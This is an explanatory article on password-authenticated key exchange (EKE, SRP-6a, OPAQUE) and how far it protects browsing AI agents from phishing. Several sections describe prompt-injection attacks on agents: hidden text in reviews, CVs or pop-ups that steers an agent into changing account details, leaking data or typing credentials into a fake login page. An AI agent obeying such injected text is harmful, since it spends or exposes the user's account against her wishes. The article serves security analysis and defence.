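# Password-authenticated key exchange and the passwords of browsing AI agents: what it protects and where injected instructions get past it

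## What happens when a person or an AI agent logs in to a website?

A password-authenticated key exchange (PAKE) is a protocol in which two parties who know the same password agree on a secret key without revealing the password. On the web, its main attraction is protection against phishing, in which a fake site impersonates a real one to collect passwords. Typing a password into the fake site reveals it, but running a PAKE with the site reveals almost nothing. Browsers do not offer PAKE logins today, and people still type their passwords into ordinary forms.

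People increasingly leave the typing to browsing agents, which are AI models that read web pages and click, type and navigate on a user's behalf. Text on a page can change what an agent does, even when the page does not impersonate anyone. It is therefore an open question how much of a PAKE's protection remains when an agent handles the password.

A traveller has an account with a train company at rail.example, with a password and a stored payment card. She wants a seat to Edinburgh on Friday morning. She can book it herself or ask a browsing agent to book it with her saved account.

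### An ordinary login

If she logs in herself, she opens rail.example, types the password into the form's password field and presses the button. The browser masks the characters on the screen. Otherwise, as Educated Guesswork's *A look at password security, Part III* explains, it sends the contents of the field to the server like any other text.

The password travels inside TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that encrypts traffic between browser and server, so an eavesdropper on the station's wireless network gets only scrambled data. The server decrypts the traffic and, at least briefly, holds the password as plain text. It combines the password with a salt (a random value stored with the account), runs the result through a one-way function called a hash, and compares the output with the one on file. The salt keeps two customers with the same password from having the same hash.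 NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the US standards institute's guidelines on digital identity, requires both the protected channel and the salted hash. NIST also calls for a hash that is slow to compute, so that a thief who steals the password file needs substantial computation for each guess, and it limits failed attempts on an account to 100.

These measures all depend on the server being honest. They hinder eavesdroppers, thieves who have stolen the password file, and strangers guessing at the login page. They don't protect the password from whoever runs the server that receives the form, because that server receives the full password. The password is also the same at every login, so capturing it once is enough to log in later.

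Once the hashes match, the server no longer needs the password. It generates a fresh random secret and sends it to the browser, usually in a cookie, and the browser attaches the cookie to every later request. This logged-in state is called a session. NIST's *Session Management* describes the cookie as a short-term secret that keeps a session going, not as an authenticator. NIST also wants sites to ask for a new login from time to time, to confirm that the customer is still at the machine. Between those checks, the train company's server relies only on the cookie, so it cannot tell a booking the traveller makes from one that someone else makes at her unlocked laptop.

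### What a certificate proves

Before any of this, the browser has to establish that it has reached rail.example. The server presents a certificate, a signed document in which a certificate authority (an organisation that browsers trust for this purpose) ties a public key to a domain name. *Service Identity in TLS* (Saint-Andre and Salz, 2023), the internet standard for this check, describes it as comparing the "presented identity", the name in the certificate, with the "reference identity", the name the client expected. If the two match and the certificate is otherwise valid, the connection goes ahead.

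The weak point is where the expected name comes from. According to the standard, a user may type it, someone may have configured it in advance, or it may come from a reference such as a link. Suppose the traveller gets an email about a delayed train and follows its link to rail-tickets.example. Her browser uses rail-tickets.example as the expected name, receives a valid certificate for that name, and reports no problem. It can check the certificate against the address in the link, but it can't check whether that is the address she meant to visit.

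It is also not hard to get a certificate for a fake site. The most common kind shows only that the holder controls the domain. *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware* (Aas, 2015) explained why Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates, did not think it should police phishing when issuing certificates of this kind. Certificate authorities see little of what a site contains, the content can change much faster than anyone can issue or revoke a certificate, and an attacker whom one authority turns away can try another. Let's Encrypt still checked applicants against Google's list of dangerous sites for some years, but stopped in January 2019.

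In *TLS Certificate and Domain Feature Analysis of Phishing Domains*, Pelekoudas, Bolis and colleagues (2026) tested whether certificates can reveal fake sites. They compared 762 .dk (Danish) domains reported for phishing with popular Danish sites and with little-visited ones. The phishing domains differed from the popular sites but looked much like the little-visited ones, and no single feature was a reliable sign of phishing. The researchers found certificates for only 35% of the phishing domains, but they also found none for 12% of the popular sites. The database they searched was probably incomplete, so the 35% is a poor measure of how many fake sites use encryption. Bitdefender, the antivirus company, reported that most phishing sites use encryption. Its article was about Google's decision to retire the padlock icon in Chrome, after research in 2021 in which only 11% of Chrome users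 correctly understood what the padlock meant.

Phishing therefore works without breaking the encryption. The operator of the fake site copies the look of rail.example, obtains a genuine certificate for a different name and receives the password over a sound TLS connection. Even a regional train company can be a target. APWG, an industry group that collects reports of phishing attacks, counted 941 impersonated brands in three months (*Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026*, 2026). Half of them suffered five attacks or fewer, and phishers keep building page templates for lesser-known and regional names.

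NIST says that passwords "are not phishing-resistant". It reserves that term for protocols that keep secrets from an impostor "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", the claimant being the person who logs in. The definition is the same whether the victim reached the fake site by email or through a search engine. A PAKE is meant to meet that standard while keeping the password. The client proves that it knows the password without ever sending it, so the traveller would not have to notice anything wrong with the address.

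### The agent's loop

Now suppose she gives the job to the agent. According to *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, 2025), a browsing agent observes the page, reasons about the next step, carries out one action, receives the new state of the page, and repeats this loop until the task is complete. The software around the model supplies the page as text extracted from its code, as a screenshot, or as both, along with a list of permitted actions, such as opening an address, typing into a field or submitting a form.

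For the Edinburgh ticket, the first page has a search form, and the model outputs an action that fills it in. The agent then selects a Friday morning train from the timetable. When the site asks for a login, the agent enters the traveller's details, gets the same kind of session a person would, and pays. Agents could already do much of this in May 2025, when the best system that Mudryi and colleagues listed completed 89% of tasks on WebVoyager, a benchmark that uses popular live websites and includes flight booking.

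Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LoginTrap*, write one turn of the loop as an equation:

aₜ = Π(sₜ, T, B, Hₜ)

Here aₜ is the action at step t, and Π is the agent with its underlying model. The agent's observation of the current page is sₜ, and Hₜ is the record of earlier observations and actions. T is the user's task, which in the example is the request for a Friday train. B is background information the user supplied, which might include the traveller's name, her travel preferences and, in the crudest setup, her password. The model context is everything the model can read at a given moment.

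The traveller writes T and B, and whoever controls the page writes sₜ. Because every observation goes into the record, that person also writes part of Hₜ at every later step.

Traditional software usually reads untrusted web pages without harm because a programmer fixed its sequence of steps beforehand. An agent works out its steps as it goes, based on the task and what it has just read. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, identify this as one of the main differences between agents and traditional systems. It makes an agent useful on a train site it has never seen before, but it also allows the words on the page to influence the agent's next step.

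### One stream of text

The equation has four separate inputs, but a language model receives the request T and the page sₜ as one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text it processes. It predicts what comes next from the whole sequence, which makes it hard for the model to take orders only from T and treat sₜ only as information.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older problem in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing their own command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that it never interprets the text as a command. A language model has no such separate channel and no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Developers can label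 page text as data, or train the model to give priority to its real instructions. These measures make a successful attack less likely, but David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be fixed as thoroughly as SQL injection. The argument rests on how the models work and is not a proof. It supports using ordinary, non-AI code to limit what the system can do, rather than counting on the model to resist.

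Injected instructions are text that someone places in a page, email or other content and that an agent then treats as commands. The research literature mostly calls this "indirect prompt injection". The attacker doesn't need direct access to the agent. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV instructing the screening software to approve it. On rail.example, the text might appear in a passenger's review or an advertisement. If the AI system only summarises pages, the text may do no more than slant its answer. If the system can also act on what it reads, the same kind of text can trigger actions that the user never asked for or expose sensitive parts of the model context, according to *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026).

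David C proposes thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program whose privileges are exploited by someone with fewer privileges. The description fits the traveller's agent fairly well, because the agent can spend money from her account and a stranger who writes reviews on rail.example cannot.

### Two threats

There are now two quite different ways for the booking to go wrong.

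In one kind of attack, a fake site deceives the client, whether browser or agent, about the site's identity. The agent is still trying to do what the traveller asked, and entering her password would be correct if the site were the real rail.example. Phishing has always worked this way, and a PAKE defends against it.

In the other case, content changes what the client tries to do, and nobody has to impersonate anyone. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) describes an earlier test, WASP, which put its instructions into Reddit comments and GitLab issues, where any user can write. The traveller's agent might be on the real rail.example, with a valid certificate and a genuine login, when a passenger's review steers it into changing the email address on her account. Even a strong check on the server's identity would pass, because the server is the right one.

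*Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) divides this second threat into two kinds. In "control-flow hijacking", the agent abandons its task, for instance to leak data or transfer money. In "outcome manipulation", the agent keeps to its task but the attacker influences the result, so the traveller gets a ticket to Edinburgh, though perhaps on the train the attacker prefers. The paper excludes content that would mislead a person just as well, such as a batch of fake good reviews. That distinction is sensible but not always clear in practice, since a notice that customers must log in before they can see fares might also fool a person in a hurry.

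Guo and colleagues built an attack that uses a notice of roughly that sort and combines the two threats. The agent arrives at a copy of an ordinary page, where a pop-up makes logging in look necessary to continue. This changes the agent's plan, since the task may not have required a login, and leads it to a fake login page where the attacker collects what it enters. In most of their trials, the agent went through with the login. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*, by contrast, assumes that website owners are trustworthy, so a defence that does well under its assumptions could still fail against an attacker who owns the page.

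Suppose rail.example and the traveller's agent both support a PAKE. If the agent lands on a fake rail site and runs the protocol there, the site's operator learns almost nothing about the password. But text on that page might instead lead the agent to type the password into an ordinary form. Or the agent might log in to the real site correctly and then read the review that diverts it to another task. How much has the PAKE protected in each case?

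## How does a PAKE stop a fake site from learning a password?

Suppose the traveller's client (her browser or the software around her agent) starts to log in to the fake site, rail-tickets.example. Sending a hash instead of the password would hardly help, because people choose passwords that others can guess. The fake site's operator can hash every entry in a list of common passwords and look for a match. Mixing a fresh random number into the hash at each login doesn't help either, because the operator also knows that number and can mix it into every guess.

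Cryptographers call this an offline guessing attack, or a dictionary attack. With one suitable message from the victim, the attacker can test guesses on their own computer as fast as it will run. The attempts never reach rail.example, so its limit on failed logins doesn't slow them down. A PAKE has to prevent this even when the attacker is the other party to the login and makes up its half of the messages.

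### Encrypted Key Exchange

*Encrypted Key Exchange* (Bellovin and Merritt, 1992) was the first paper to pose this problem and offer a solution. It begins with a scheme that fails. Alice picks a random key, encrypts it with the password and sends it to Bob, and they both use that key to encrypt the messages that follow. An eavesdropper who has recorded the conversation can guess a password, decrypt the first message with it, and try the resulting key on the second message. If the output is recognizable text, such as "Terminal type:", the guess was right. Bellovin and Merritt assumed that many passwords would be weak enough to guess, and they cite an audit that cracked 25% of 15,000 password entries.

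The Encrypted Key Exchange (EKE) protocol uses the password to encrypt only data that already looks random. Decrypting it with a wrong password gives data that looks just as random, so an attacker can't tell a wrong guess from the right one.

EKE works especially well with Diffie-Hellman key exchange, an older method for two people to agree on a secret key while others listen. Alice and Bob publicly agree on a large prime p and a base g. They do all their arithmetic modulo p, keeping only the remainder after dividing by p. Alice picks a random secret a and sends g^a. Bob picks a random secret b and sends g^b. Alice raises Bob's number to the power a, Bob raises Alice's to the power b, and both get g^(ab). A listener sees g^a and g^b, but when p is large enough, nobody knows a practical way to compute g^(ab) from them, or a from g^a. However, Diffie-Hellman alone doesn't tell Alice who is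 at the other end.

In EKE, Alice and Bob encrypt g^a and g^b with the password before sending them. An eavesdropper who tries a wrong password gets two meaningless numbers but can't tell that the guess was wrong. Even the right password yields only g^a and g^b, which aren't enough to compute the key and test the guess against the rest of the conversation.

In the last step of a PAKE, called key confirmation, each side proves that it computed the same key. Alice encrypts a random number with the new key and expects Bob to return it in another encrypted message, and Bob tests her in the same way. An impostor who used the wrong password has the wrong key and cannot return the number.

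The encrypted data has to look random in every respect, which is hard to arrange. Bellovin and Merritt also tried EKE with RSA, another public-key system, in which one part of the public key is always an odd number. An attacker can therefore reject any password guess that decrypts to an even number. Each login uses a new key, so each recorded login rules out about half of the remaining candidates, and about twenty would cut a list of a million passwords down to one. Bellovin and Merritt fixed this by adding 1 to the number half of the time, at random. In a talk titled *Encrypted Key Exchange* (2006), Bellovin reported that others had since cracked every variant of the scheme except the original.

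### What the site stores

Alice and Bob both need the password itself to run EKE. A PAKE in which both sides hold the same secret is called a balanced PAKE. This kind suits a laptop joining a home Wi-Fi network, and David Wong notes in an explainer on PAKEs that the Wi-Fi security standard WPA3 uses a balanced PAKE called Dragonfly.

If a website with a million customers uses a balanced PAKE, a thief who steals its stored secrets can use them directly to log in as those customers, as Hao, Bag and colleagues point out in *Owl*. In an augmented PAKE, the site stores only a verifier, a value computed from the password that can be turned back into it only by guessing. Bellovin and Merritt adapted their protocol in this way in *Augmented Encrypted Key Exchange*, but acknowledged that someone who steals the verifiers can still guess passwords offline and pose as the site to its customers. The thief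 can't pose as a customer to the site until a guess succeeds.

### SRP-6a step by step

The Secure Remote Password protocol (SRP) is the most widely used augmented PAKE. Thomas Wu developed it at Stanford in 1997 to log Java programs in to a university server, according to his slides, *Secure Remote Password SRP Authentication*. In *The Secure Remote Password Protocol* (1998), Wu claimed that SRP resists dictionary attacks from both eavesdroppers and active intruders, and that a thief could not directly use a stolen password database. Dayanikli and Lehmann, in *Provable Security Analysis of the Secure Remote Password Protocol*, list 1Password, Telegram, Proton Mail and Apple's HomeKit among the products that use it. The account below follows their full description of the current version, SRP-6a.

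Everyone knows three numbers in advance. The first is a large prime p for which (p − 1)/2 is also prime. The second is a base g whose powers give every non-zero remainder modulo p. The third is a multiplier k, which is a hash of p and g.

When the traveller registers, someone has to compute her verifier. The calculation starts from a random salt s, her username and her password:

x = H(s, username, password)

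v = g^x

H is a hash function. The site stores s and v but doesn't need x, which serves as a private key and which the client can recompute from the password when needed. Many formal models assume for simplicity that the site receives the password at registration and computes v itself, but the client can compute v and send only s and v, as 1Password's client does.

At login, the site picks a fresh random number b and sends the salt together with

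B = kv + g^b

This is an ordinary Diffie-Hellman value, g^b, with a multiple of the verifier added to disguise it. (The addition looks odd beside EKE's encryption. Wu wanted to stay clear of existing patents.) The client computes x from the salt and the password, picks its own random number a, and forms

A = g^a

Each side also computes u, a hash of A and B. Then each computes the shared key in its own way:

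client: (B − k·g^x)^(a+ux)

site: (A·v^u)^b

If the password is right, k·g^x equals kv, so the client gets g^b when it subtracts k·g^x from B. It then raises g^b to the power a + ux. The site computes A·v^u, which is g^a·g^(ux), or g^(a+ux), and raises it to the power b. Both results are g^(b(a+ux)).

In the next step, key confirmation, the client sends A along with a hash of A, B and its key. The site computes the same hash from its own key and ends the exchange if the two hashes differ. If they match, the site replies with a second hash, which also depends on the key, and the client checks it. Both sides then hash the shared value once more to get the session key.

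The client has to give its proof first. A client can compute the key that would go with any password by putting the corresponding x into its formula, so if the site proved itself first, a stranger could start a login under the traveller's name, save the site's proof, and test a list of passwords against it offline. A site can't do the same with the client's proof, as a small example shows.

### The same login with small numbers

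Take p = 23, g = 5 and k = 3. Let the hash of the traveller's salt, username and password be x = 6, so that rail.example has stored v = 5^6, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23. At this login the client picks a = 4 and sends A = 5^4, which leaves 4. The site picks b = 3, so g^b = 5^3, which leaves 10. Suppose u comes out as 2.

Now suppose that a fake site runs the same protocol. It has no verifier, so its operator guesses a password, for which x would be 7, and computes a verifier from the guess. The operator can send the traveller's real salt, because rail.example gives it to anybody who starts a login under her username. (In reality u would change along with B. The example keeps it at 2 so that the columns are easy to compare.)

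| Step | Real site (x = 6) | Fake site (guesses x = 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier the site uses | 5^6 → 8 | 5^7 → 17 |
| B = kv + g^b | 3·8 + 10 = 34 → 11 | 3·17 + 10 = 61 → 15 |
| Client removes k·g^x = 24 | 11 − 24 = −13 → 10 | 15 − 24 = −9 → 14 |
| Client's key, exponent 4 + 2·6 = 16 | 10^16 → 4 | 14^16 → 8 |
| Site computes A·v^u | 4·8² = 256 → 3 | 4·17² = 1156 → 6 |
| Site's key, exponent 3 | 3³ = 27 → 4 | 6³ = 216 → 9 |

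With the real site, both keys are 4, so confirmation succeeds. With the fake site, the client's key is 8 and the site's is 9. The client sends a hash involving the 8 as its proof. The operator computes the hash for 9, sees that it doesn't match, and learns that the guess was wrong. The operator can't produce the second hash, so the client refuses the login.

To test x = 6 later against a saved copy of the client's proof, the operator would need a different exponent. The operator knows the exponent for x = 7 because it made B by adding 3·17 to 5^3. For x = 6, the client's subtraction gives 14, so the operator needs to find which power of 5 leaves 14 modulo 23. There are only 22 possibilities to try, and the answer is 21. 3^21 then leaves 8, which is the client's key, so a fake site could break this toy version in moments.

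Real groups are much larger. Hao and colleagues discuss a prime of 3,072 bits, which has more than 900 digits, and there is no practical way to find the exponent in a group of that size. The operator knows only the one exponent chosen in advance, and so can test only one password per run.

### What k and u are for

Earlier versions of SRP had no k, so the site sent v + g^b. Both terms are powers of g, and either could be the verifier. Wu later noticed that a malicious site could therefore send the sum of the verifiers for two guessed passwords and test both in one run. Multiplying v by k prevents this, provided that the attacker doesn't know which power of g equals k. SRP-6 set k to 3, as in the example, and SRP-6a replaced the 3 with a hash.

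The number u protects against a thief who has stolen v. If the thief knew u in advance, they could choose an A that cancels v^u out of the site's formula and log in without finding x. Because u is a hash of A and B, nobody can know it before choosing A. Stanford's design page for SRP adds simpler checks. For example, the site must end the login if A is 0 modulo p, because its key would then be 0 whatever the password was.

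Repairs like these leave some doubt. Cryptography Engineering's *Should you use SRP* counts five earlier versions, all with vulnerabilities, and attributes the soundness of the current one more to attrition than to design. The original paper discussed attacks at length but had no real proof of security. Dayanikli and Lehmann gave the first proof much later, for SRP-6a. It depends on a new assumption, roughly that nobody can prepare a B that works for two passwords at once, which they expect to hold but could not derive from any better-studied problem. I would be surprised if a fake site could defeat SRP-6a, though the case for its security still rests partly on nobody having broken it.

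### OPAQUE

SRP has another weakness, which concerns thieves more than fake sites. Because rail.example gives the traveller's salt to anyone who asks, someone planning to steal its password file can collect her salt beforehand and spend months computing the verifiers of likely passwords. Once they have the file, they only need to look up her verifier among those they computed. Hao and colleagues note that the salt forces them to build a separate table for each customer, which makes the attack require a lot of computation but doesn't prevent it.

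OPAQUE, which Jarecki, Krawczyk and Xu designed in 2018, uses a secret equivalent of the salt. *The OPAQUE Augmented Password-Authenticated Key Exchange (aPAKE) Protocol* (Bourdrez, Krawczyk and colleagues, 2025), or RFC 9807, specifies the protocol. The Internet Research Task Force published it in July 2025 as an informational document, not an official internet standard.

The central component is an oblivious pseudorandom function, which computes a result from the client's password and the site's secret key. The client learns the result but nothing else about the key, and the site learns neither the password nor the result.

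Arithmetic modulo 23 can show how this works, although OPAQUE normally uses elliptic curves. Suppose the client's hash turns the password into the number 8. The client picks a random exponent, 3, and sends the remainder when 8³ is divided by 23, which is 6. The site raises 6 to the power of its secret key, 5, and returns the remainder, 2. The client then removes its own exponent by raising 2 to the power 4, which gives 16. (The powers of 8 repeat after eleven steps, and 3·4 = 12 is one more than eleven, so the power 4 undoes the power 3.) This is the same remainder that 8⁵, the password number raised to the site's key, would give. If the client had picked 2 as its exponent, it would have sent 18 and still have ended up with 16. The site can't work out the password number from the 6, because every other password number in this group would also produce 6 with some choice of exponent.

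At registration, the client puts the result through a deliberately slow hash and derives several keys from the output. One is a private key for logging in, and the client gives the site the matching public key. Another lets the client make an authentication tag, a short code that only a holder of the same key can produce. The tag covers the site's own public key, and the client puts the tag in a small record called an envelope, which the site stores. The site never sees the password, even during registration.

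In the 2018 design, the envelope held the client's encrypted private key. In the version by Bourdrez and colleagues, the client instead derives the key again at each login. The site still encrypts the envelope before sending it, using a fresh random value each time. This hides whether an account exists and whether its owner has changed the password. Hiding password changes answers one of the objections that Hao and colleagues raised against the original design.

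A login takes three messages:

1. The client sends the disguised password number and a fresh Diffie-Hellman value.
2. The site returns its half of the oblivious calculation, the encrypted envelope, a Diffie-Hellman value of its own and a proof that it has computed the shared key.
3. The client opens the envelope, checks the tag and the site's proof, and sends its own proof.

The client uses the tag to check that the public key is the one it saw at registration. This check doesn't need a certificate, but registration does need a secure connection to the right site.

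A fake site has neither the secret key nor the envelope. Its operator can invent a key, work out what the client would derive from one guessed password, and build an envelope to match. If the guess is wrong, the tag fails verification and the client never sends its third message, so the operator learns that the guess failed. To limit each envelope to one guess, the specification requires a type of tag for which it is infeasible to find a single message and tag that are valid under two different keys. With a weaker type, one envelope might fit many passwords, and the operator could test them all at once.

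OPAQUE also lets the site prove itself first, which would be dangerous in SRP. This is safe in OPAQUE because the site applies its secret key to only one password per run, so a stranger posing as the traveller would have to send the site another request to test another password against the site's proof.

The protection is weaker after a server break-in. A thief who takes the secret key along with the records can guess passwords offline, and the slow hash only makes each guess slower. Bourdrez and colleagues call this inevitable for any augmented PAKE that runs on a single server. Splitting the secret key among several servers would help, but their specification doesn't cover it.

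SRP and OPAQUE also depend on Diffie-Hellman problems that a large quantum computer could solve. Vos, Jarecki and Wood (2026), in *Hybrid Post-Quantum Password Authenticated Key Exchange*, describe an augmented PAKE meant to resist quantum attacks. The document was still a draft in July 2026.

### One guess per run

No protocol can stop an attacker from guessing a password and trying it. A PAKE formally guarantees that the attacker can do no better than that, and gets at most one guess for each run of the protocol they take part in.

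Bellare, Pointcheval and Rogaway (2000), in *Authenticated Key Exchange Secure against Dictionary Attacks*, put this in terms of what an attack costs. In a good protocol, the attacker's chance of success depends on how often they interact with the honest parties, and hardly at all on how much computing they do in between. If all passwords are equally likely, that chance is roughly

n/N + ε

where n is the number of runs in which the attacker interferes, N is the number of possible passwords, and ε is a tiny allowance for breaking the underlying cryptography. With a four-digit PIN and ten runs, it comes to about one in a thousand. Listening to other people's logins adds almost nothing.

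Some passwords are more common than others, and people use the same one on several sites. *Universally Composable Password-Based Key Exchange* (Canetti, Halevi and colleagues, 2005) defines security without assuming anything about how people choose their passwords or whether those passwords are related. Definitions in this style compare the real protocol with an imaginary one run by a trusted referee. In the version that Dayanikli and Lehmann use, the referee takes a password from each side and gives both the same random key if the passwords match. The attacker may submit one guess per party in each run, and learns only whether it was right. A protocol is secure if no observer can tell it apart from the referee's version, even an observer who chose the passwords. A guess at a very common password may still succeed, but the attacker can't make a second guess against the same party in that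 run.

These guarantees are proved for protocols, and a program that implements a protocol may not provide them. Dayanikli and Lehmann cite researchers who timed some SRP implementations and learned enough to guess passwords offline. Bourdrez and colleagues acknowledge that the published proof for OPAQUE covers a single server key, and that nobody has analysed their version with several keys.

### What the client must not do

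The guarantee also depends on the client following the protocol. In the model of Bellare and colleagues, an honest client is an algorithm that takes the password and the incoming messages, returns exactly what the protocol prescribes, and doesn't put the password anywhere else. The attacker can read, alter and invent messages on the network, but can't make the client depart from the protocol.

Bellare and colleagues also consider passwords that leak in some other way. They call this corruption, and their examples are watching a user type, installing a Trojan horse and breaking into the machine. In a milder form, the attacker gets the password from its owner "by coaxing it out of him". Their basic definition guarantees nothing about any session key after someone has been corrupted, but a stronger one still protects the sessions in which the attacker only listened.

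Ordinary phishing coaxes people into revealing their passwords. If rail-tickets.example shows a plain form and the traveller types her password into it, the site gets the password without running a PAKE, so the attack doesn't contradict any theorem about PAKEs.

The definition of Canetti and colleagues has the same limit, though it is very general. The client receives the password from outside, and the referee doesn't control what else happens to it there. The attacker still gets only one guess per run, but that guess will be correct if the attacker has already learned the password. A browsing agent's protection therefore depends on whether the password can leave by another route.

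### What a fake site still learns

Even when the client does everything right, the operator of rail-tickets.example learns the username. In EKE, Alice sends her name unencrypted, and OPAQUE leaves it to the application to send the name, perhaps with the first message. TLS doesn't hide the name from the operator, who is at the other end of the connection. If the username is an email address, the operator can then write to someone who probably has an account with rail.example. Like the operator of any website, the operator of the fake one can also see the client's network address and the time of the visit.

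SRP leaks slightly more. Dayanikli and Lehmann describe an attack by Hao in which a malicious site can rule out four possible verifiers in one run, but they consider this negligible because there are so many.

The operator learns much more if the traveller registers at the fake site instead of logging in. Registration gives a site the material it needs to check her password later, and a dishonest site can use the same material to test guesses offline. This is true of both SRP and OPAQUE, and it matters if she picks a password she also uses on the real site.

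If a fake site's operator has stolen the traveller's verifier, v, from the real site, the fake site can complete an SRP login and her client will accept it as genuine. An earlier analysis by Sherman and colleagues treated this as a notable weakness. Dayanikli and Lehmann see it as a good sign, because if someone with only the verifier can play the site's part convincingly, the client's messages can't be giving away the password. Both readings seem fair, since the password stays hidden but the traveller may trust the wrong site with whatever she enters next.

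Without a stolen verifier, the operator gets the answer to one guess, and another guess each time the client tries to log in again.

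## Can a fake site still guess the password or relay the login?

A fake site gets one password guess per login attempt, which is a small risk to any single user. But an attacker who lures thousands of clients gets thousands of guesses, and the real site can't count them. Christian, Gadwalkar and colleagues (2026) call this reverse online guessing in *Reverse Online Guessing Attacks on PAKE Protocols*. The attacker poses as the site and tries a password on each client that tries to log in, whereas in ordinary online guessing the attacker poses as a customer and tries passwords at the real site.

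### One guess for every attempt

To test a guess, the attacker runs the protocol with data computed from the guessed password, as the fake site did in the SRP example. The attacker can invent the salt, because the client has no record of the real one to compare it with. If the guess is right, key confirmation succeeds and the client accepts the fake site as rail.example.

No PAKE can avoid this if the client recognises the site only by the password, because anyone with the right password can then impersonate the site. Christian and colleagues adapted the attack to EKE, its augmented version, SRP, OPAQUE, Dragonfly and Owl. The proof that an impostor can't learn Owl's session key, for example, applies only if the impostor guesses the password wrong.

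A wrong guess looks to the traveller like a typing error, so she will probably try again and give the attacker another guess. Real typing errors complicate the attack slightly. If she mistypes her password and the attacker guesses the mistyped version, the client will accept a password that rail.example would refuse. The attacker therefore has to check a successful guess by logging in to the real site.

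### What the real site sees

Until that login, rail.example receives no sign of the attack, so its limit on failed attempts has no effect, and neither do other common defences, such as blocking suspicious network addresses or setting puzzles to keep out bots. Each failed guess is visible only to the client it targeted, and the attacker can make detection harder by stopping after a few guesses per client. A site that detects ordinary guessing can protect all its customers at once, but a client that detects this attack protects only itself.

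A second login step may not help much either. An unexpected login code or approval request might alert the customer to ordinary guessing, but in the reverse attack she is trying to log in and expects one. Christian and colleagues point out that the attacker can log in to the real site with the guessed password and forward the code she types, or wait for her to approve the login on her phone.

Joseph Bonneau's 2012 analysis of 70 million passwords put their security at about 10 bits against an attacker who tries a few popular passwords on many accounts. Ten bits correspond to 1,024 equally likely possibilities, so by this estimate ten guesses per account would open about 1% of accounts. If a fake site drew 100,000 clients into ten attempts each, its operator would get about 1,000 passwords. An ordinary phishing form would have collected a password from everyone who filled it in, so the PAKE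 would still have prevented about 99% of the thefts.

The 1% is only an illustration. Christian and colleagues did not try the attack on a real system, and the rate depends on how well people choose their passwords. They also assume the attacker can divert a large number of logins, by deception or by compromising network equipment, and does not care whose accounts they get. An attacker who wanted a particular traveller's account would usually need more than a few guesses.

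### Clients that retry on their own

A person who keeps failing to log in may give up or become suspicious, but an automated client may keep trying. Christian and colleagues are especially worried about home Wi-Fi, where devices use Dragonfly to join WPA3 networks. Devices connect automatically to networks they recognise, so an attacker can collect login attempts by imitating one. The laptop, printer and television all use the same password, so guesses against any of them help the attacker find it. This lets the attacker target a particular network.

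Their paper doesn't discuss AI agents, but the same reasoning suggests that an agent could make guessing easier. An agent that has to book a ticket may keep retrying a failed login after a person would have stopped in frustration. Ten attempts by one agent would supply the ten guesses in the estimate above. Several agents sharing an account would resemble the devices on a home network. We don't know how often agents would do this, since websites don't offer them PAKE logins to retry.

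The software around the model could limit login attempts. *Mutual Authentication Protocol for HTTP* (Oiwa, Watanabe and colleagues, 2017) specifies a PAKE for web logins and advises clients not to start a second key exchange while handling the same page request. The advice is meant to prevent endless loops, and an agent could get round it by requesting the page again. A stricter client might stop after the first failure with a saved password. Software doesn't mistype, so unless the customer has changed her password, the failure suggests a fault or a fake site.

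A long random password makes the guessing useless. Sixteen random letters and digits allow 62¹⁶ combinations, or about 5 × 10²⁸. By the n/N formula, a trillion login attempts would give the attacker a chance of only about 2 in 10¹⁷. A list of common passwords wouldn't help. People find such passwords hard to remember, but an agent's software only has to store one.

OPAQUE offers another way to use that storage. According to the specification on the website of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, a client can save the strong value it derives at registration from the password and the site's secret key, then log in with that value instead of the password. A fake site would have to guess the saved value, which should be infeasible even if the password is weak.

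### What a required certificate changes

Christian and colleagues also looked for the attack with ProVerif and CPSA, two programs that search a model of a protocol for flaws. Such models treat the cryptography as unbreakable and give the attacker no way to guess even a weak password, so they would normally miss the attack. The researchers therefore had the registration step leak the password data, to represent a correct guess. For EKE, augmented EKE, SRP, Dragonfly and OPAQUE, the programs then found that a client could complete a login in which the real site had taken no part.

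The test gives the attacker the password, so comparing two versions of the same protocol shows whether a server certificate still protects the login. An older standard for using SRP inside TLS 1.2 allows logins with or without a server certificate. Without one, CPSA found runs in which the client completed a login with the attacker alone. When a certificate was required, the client and the real server agreed on every value in every run, because the attacker couldn't sign the server's messages even with a correct guess. CPSA finished its search, so the model contains no other kind of run.

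This result assumes that the private keys of the servers and certificate authorities are safe from the attacker. But on the web, rail-tickets.example has a genuine certificate for its own name, so it passes an ordinary certificate check and its operator can guess the password as before. Checking certificates prevents this only if the client also records that the password belongs to rail.example and uses it nowhere else. Christian and colleagues mention a similar option, in which the client saves the server's public key at registration.

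For a traveller who uses a borrowed computer with nothing saved on it, they suggest showing a picture she chose at registration. OPAQUE could keep the picture in its envelope, and she would stop the login if it didn't appear. Some banks once used a similar system called SiteKey. It failed partly because customers overlooked missing pictures, and partly because a fake site could fetch the right picture from the bank before the customer entered a password. With a PAKE, the client could always show a picture, and an attacker would need the password to fetch the right one. The traveller would still have to notice a wrong picture.

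### Relaying the login

The operator of a fake site can also relay the login instead of guessing the password, by passing messages between the client and the real site. In *PAKE-based mutual HTTP authentication for preventing phishing attacks*, Oiwa, Watanabe and Takagi describe phishing sites that already do this with ordinary passwords. Some forward a password only to check that it works. Others forward nearly everything but change selected details, such as the destination of a bank transfer, and this attack works even when the bank requires a second login step. TLS doesn't prevent relaying, because the client has a sound encrypted connection to the fake site, and the fake site has another to the real one.

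A PAKE usually defeats a relay because both ends use the new key to encrypt whatever follows. The attacker can pass the encrypted data along but can't read or alter it. But when a web login runs the PAKE inside HTTP, the protocol browsers use to request pages, TLS already encrypts the traffic. The browser and the site may therefore use the PAKE's key only to prove who they are.

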